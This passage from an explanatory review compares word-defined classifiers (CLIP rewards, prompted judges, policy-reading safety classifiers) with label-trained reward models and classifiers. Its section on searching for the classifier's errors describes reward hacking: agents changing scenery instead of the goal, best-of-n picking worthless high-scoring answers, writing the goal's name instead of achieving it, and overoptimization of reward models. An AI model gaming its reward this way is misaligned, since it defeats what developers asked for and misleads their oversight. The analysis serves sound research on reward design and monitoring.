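where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, this equals the original reward. With α = 1, the picture affects the reward only through v(s)·(t − b), as in a zero-shot classifier with two classes. Intermediate values mostly worked better than either extreme, probably because the direction t − b leaves out some relevant information.

The humanoid results use the reward without a baseline. For each task, the experimenters chose the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward, and one of them watched 100 of its attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

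| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, raising the arms, doing the splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing well enough. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot, because its feet are round.

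The robot never learned to kneel with three smaller CLIP models, including ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, but succeeded every time with the largest public model, ViT-bigG/14. The agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so a developer could not have used it to predict where the jump in success would occur.

The simulation's appearance also affected the success rate. With the simulator's original colors and camera, the kneeling robot succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colors raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Like satellite images, the original pictures probably looked too different from captioned web photos. The experimenters could change the simulation's appearance to suit the classifier, which is rarely possible in the real world.

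The study shows that one sentence can be enough to specify some goals. It did not include a second reward model trained on human labels, so we can't tell which kind would have generalized better.

### Searching for the classifier's errors

Training an agent with a classifier as its reward is a search for whatever scores highest, including inputs the classifier scores wrongly. This problem doesn't arise when sorting photos. Accuracy on a fixed test set can miss it, because that measure weights each kind of error by how often it occurs in the set.

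Suppose an agent could choose the scenery in the earlier two-feature case, where a head scores pictures by 2c + wb. Replacing land with water raises the score by 2w, as much as increasing the core feature c by w. That increase is one standard deviation of the core feature for the text head (w = 1) and 2.94 standard deviations for the head trained on biased labels. The text head gives a smaller reward for changing the scenery, but an agent that finds this easier than changing the bird will still learn to do it.

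Errors that are too rare to affect test accuracy can also become common. Imagine a classifier that gives the top score to one worthless answer in 1,000 and is otherwise always right. Its accuracy on randomly chosen answers is 99.9%. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a worthless one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 10% for 100 answers and 63% for 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it also makes the worthless answers more frequent.

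Defining a class in words doesn't remove such errors. For example, text heads respond to words printed in a picture. An agent that can display text might therefore write the name of its goal instead of achieving it. The humanoid could change the picture only by moving its body, so it had few ways to earn reward without achieving its goal. Rocamonde and colleagues leave for future work how well CLIP rewards hold up under stronger optimization, and they recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

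### Prompted judges and trained reward models

Developers of chat models face the same choice between words and labels. They often train these models against a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual design replaces a language model's output layer with a new linear head that gives each answer y a score r(y). In this design, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

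σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Training raises the probability of the choices people made. The alternative is to prompt a chat model with a written description of a good answer and ask it which of two answers is better.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained reward models on either UltraFeedback (general instructions) or UltraInteract (mathematics, code and logic), and used RewardBench, a separate collection of answer pairs, as the out-of-distribution test. They also trained the judge, using a hybrid method called STaR-DPO. The judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and training favors reasoning that led to correct verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones.

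| Model | UltraFeedback (ID) | RewardBench, all (OOD) | UltraInteract (ID) | RewardBench, reasoning (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry head | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

(Mahan and colleagues give two figures for the prompted judge on RewardBench.)

The result for UltraInteract resembles that of a linear probe on biased Waterbirds labels. The trained head was about 25 points more accurate than the judge on familiar data, but on reasoning problems from another source it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. It must have relied on some cue that pointed to the wrong answer more often than not on those problems, though the experiment doesn't identify the cue. After training on UltraFeedback, whose questions are more varied, no trained model failed this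 way.

STaR-DPO learned from the same labels as the head and did best on both OOD tests in the table, so training on labels didn't have to make the judge generalize poorly on reasoning problems. But the version trained on UltraInteract was slightly less accurate than the untrained judge on the other, unrelated RewardBench categories (75.0% versus 78.0%).

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested in *GRAM* whether it helps to keep a model's language output while training on labels. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 400,000 preference pairs. One version got a new scoring head. Another read a written instruction and both answers, and learned to reply "A" or "B". A third, GRAM, was first trained to write pairs of answers without preference labels. The OOD tests were RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

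| Model | ID test | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, new scoring head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Trained to reply "A" or "B" | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 64.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 86.0% | 90.0% |

The version that replied in words scored 2.5 points lower than the new head ID and about 4 to 6 points higher OOD, although both had learned from the same labels. All the trained models scored higher OOD than ID, so the OOD pairs were evidently easier, and only differences between models on the same test are informative. FLYP applies a similar idea to CLIP by keeping the class sentences during fine-tuning.

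The two prompted models differ by 21.5 points on RewardBench, so whether a prompted judge beats a trained reward model depends a good deal on which model the developer prompts. It also depends on the choice of out-of-distribution test. An open reward model trained on other preference data scored higher than GPT-4 on RewardBench (90.4% vs. 86.0%) but lower on HHH-Alignment (84.4% vs. 90.0%).

Wang and colleagues also measured what happens when a developer optimizes against these reward models. Llama wrote up to 244 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Two other scoring models then rated that answer. The "proxy" had been trained on part of the same preference data as the reward models, and the "oracle" on separate preferences that better matched the test questions.

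Answers picked by models with a new scoring head got high proxy scores but lower oracle scores than answers picked by models that replied in words. When the baseline models had more than about 54 answers to choose from, the oracle scores of their picks began to fall, even for baselines that replied in words. GRAM largely avoided this decline. The oracle is itself a trained model and can be wrong, and the test did not include GPT-4 or any other judge that was only prompted. It is therefore unclear whether the oracle scores of prompted judges' picks would fall less than those of trained reward models' picks as the number of answers grows.

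### Prompting and fine-tuning on other text tasks

Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning often use models of very different sizes. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, avoided this by using OPT language models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for both methods. In-context learning put 16 labeled examples into the prompt without changing the model's weights, while fine-tuning used the same number of examples to change the weights. Both methods kept the model's language output and took its answer from the words "Yes" and "No".

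The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from two standard datasets, RTE and MNLI, in which shared words are a spurious cue. The OOD test, part of the HANS dataset, contains pairs of sentences that use the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge".

Fine-tuning and in-context learning were about equally accurate in distribution. Out of distribution, fine-tuning on examples from RTE was 12 points more accurate at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion. With MNLI, its lead was 9 and 8 points. At 30 billion parameters, the methods were within 2 points of each other on both datasets. But in-context learning in the largest model beat fine-tuning in the smallest by 11 points on RTE and 7 on MNLI. Larger models may therefore explain some of the earlier evidence for prompting.

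Neither method here is zero-shot, and OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how a modern chat model would generalize from only a written rule. Mosbach and colleagues also found that accuracy on just 50 OOD examples was enough to tell which versions of a fine-tuned model would generalize well.

Recent studies of zero-shot text classification mostly use ordinary test sets or mild shifts. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) compared Jev with DeBERTa on five datasets. Jev is a commercial model, released in September 2026, that returns a probability for each option a user writes. DeBERTa is a smaller language model, which they fine-tuned on labels for each dataset. They then changed how common each class was in the test data.

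Changing the class frequencies affected both models' calibration about equally. In the main test, Jev's calibration error rose significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 points. Averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts, the difference was at most one point on every dataset. This is a much easier test than HANS or Waterbirds, because changing class frequencies leaves the texts within each class unchanged and so doesn't reverse any spurious cue inside a class.

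Iqbal and colleagues also counted how many labels DeBERTa needed to become more accurate than Jev on ordinary test data. It needed 100 to 250 for hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 for HWU64, a set of requests to a home assistant. On CLINC150, another set of user requests, it was not clearly more accurate than Jev even with the full training set. The name of a request usually states what the user wants, so labels may add less there than for hate speech, where people disagree about what counts and labels show what a particular group of annotators decided.

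Other studies fit this explanation. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that prompted models matched or beat fine-tuned ones on sentiment, but that most did worse on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which covers reports of violent attacks, gives an extreme case. For the class "Bombing/Explosion", the best prompted model had an F1 score of 0.95 and the best fine-tuned model 0.96. For "Unknown", the prompted models scored 0.03 to 0.09 and the fine-tuned models 0.61 to 0.65. Human coders used "Unknown" for anything they could not assign to another class, and a model can't work out from the word alone when they would do that.

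Better definitions can close only part of the gap. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) evaluates Jev on 46 test sets from 24 research papers, prompting it with each paper's own label definitions. On 17 of the test sets, Jev scored between the paper's prompted language model and the paper's own method.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Content moderation offers a more direct comparison, because the classes are defined by a written policy that may change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labeled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy and the content as input and reason about both before classifying the content, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

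In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% right, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI made it from.

Neither document gives scores for a classifier trained only on labels. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better than a model that reads the policy. For some risks, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to select content, which a slower policy-reading model then checks.

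Training on labels improves performance less on new policies than on familiar ones. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training on existing safety datasets. On WildGuard, which resembles the training data, the model's F1 score rose from 41.0% to 79.6%. On DynaBench, which tests rules the model has not seen, it rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%. Most of what the model learned was specific to the definition of "unsafe" used in the training labels.

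Putting written policies into the training data doesn't fully solve this. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that doing so raised a small model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with policies from the same collection as the training policies, but made little difference on two others.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a more dramatic failure. It defines five policies of different strictness for the same kinds of images. The first policy allows every image, so its labels contained no unsafe examples. A model trained on them called every image safe and scored 0% under the other four policies, because F1 is zero by definition for a classifier that never reports a violation. The example shows that labels can't convey a distinction they don't contain, but few developers would train a model this way.

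### Whether the written rule decides the verdict

A CLIP text head's output always depends on its class descriptions, but a chat model's answer can also depend on the many labels and human preferences it was trained on. OpenAI, for example, trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Calling a chat model "zero-shot" therefore means only that it has seen no labels for the task at hand.

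In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether such models follow the rules in their prompts. They took content that violated a rule and deleted only that rule from the prompt. The content was now acceptable, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". It did so in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B and in 36% for DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply written policies. When the prompt contained no rules, both models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard thus seems to respond to the presence of a policy without always checking which rule applies.

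Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training had reduced the model's ability to reason about policies. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't establish that the training was the cause. Qwen3-4B also missed many violations under the full policy. If the 64% includes cases that Qwen3-4B had already labeled safe, the figure overstates how much the rules affect its answers.

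Writing out its reasoning first helped Qwen3-4B in this test, raising the rate from 64% to 82%. Mahan and colleagues found a similar effect with their prompted judge, whose accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 52.3% to 67.8% when it reasoned before answering. CLIP doesn't reason before it classifies, so its results may underestimate how much a written definition can help a model that does.

DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% on average when Li and colleagues reordered the rules, although the order should not affect any verdict. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%, so a developer who tested only the original order would have chosen DynaGuard.
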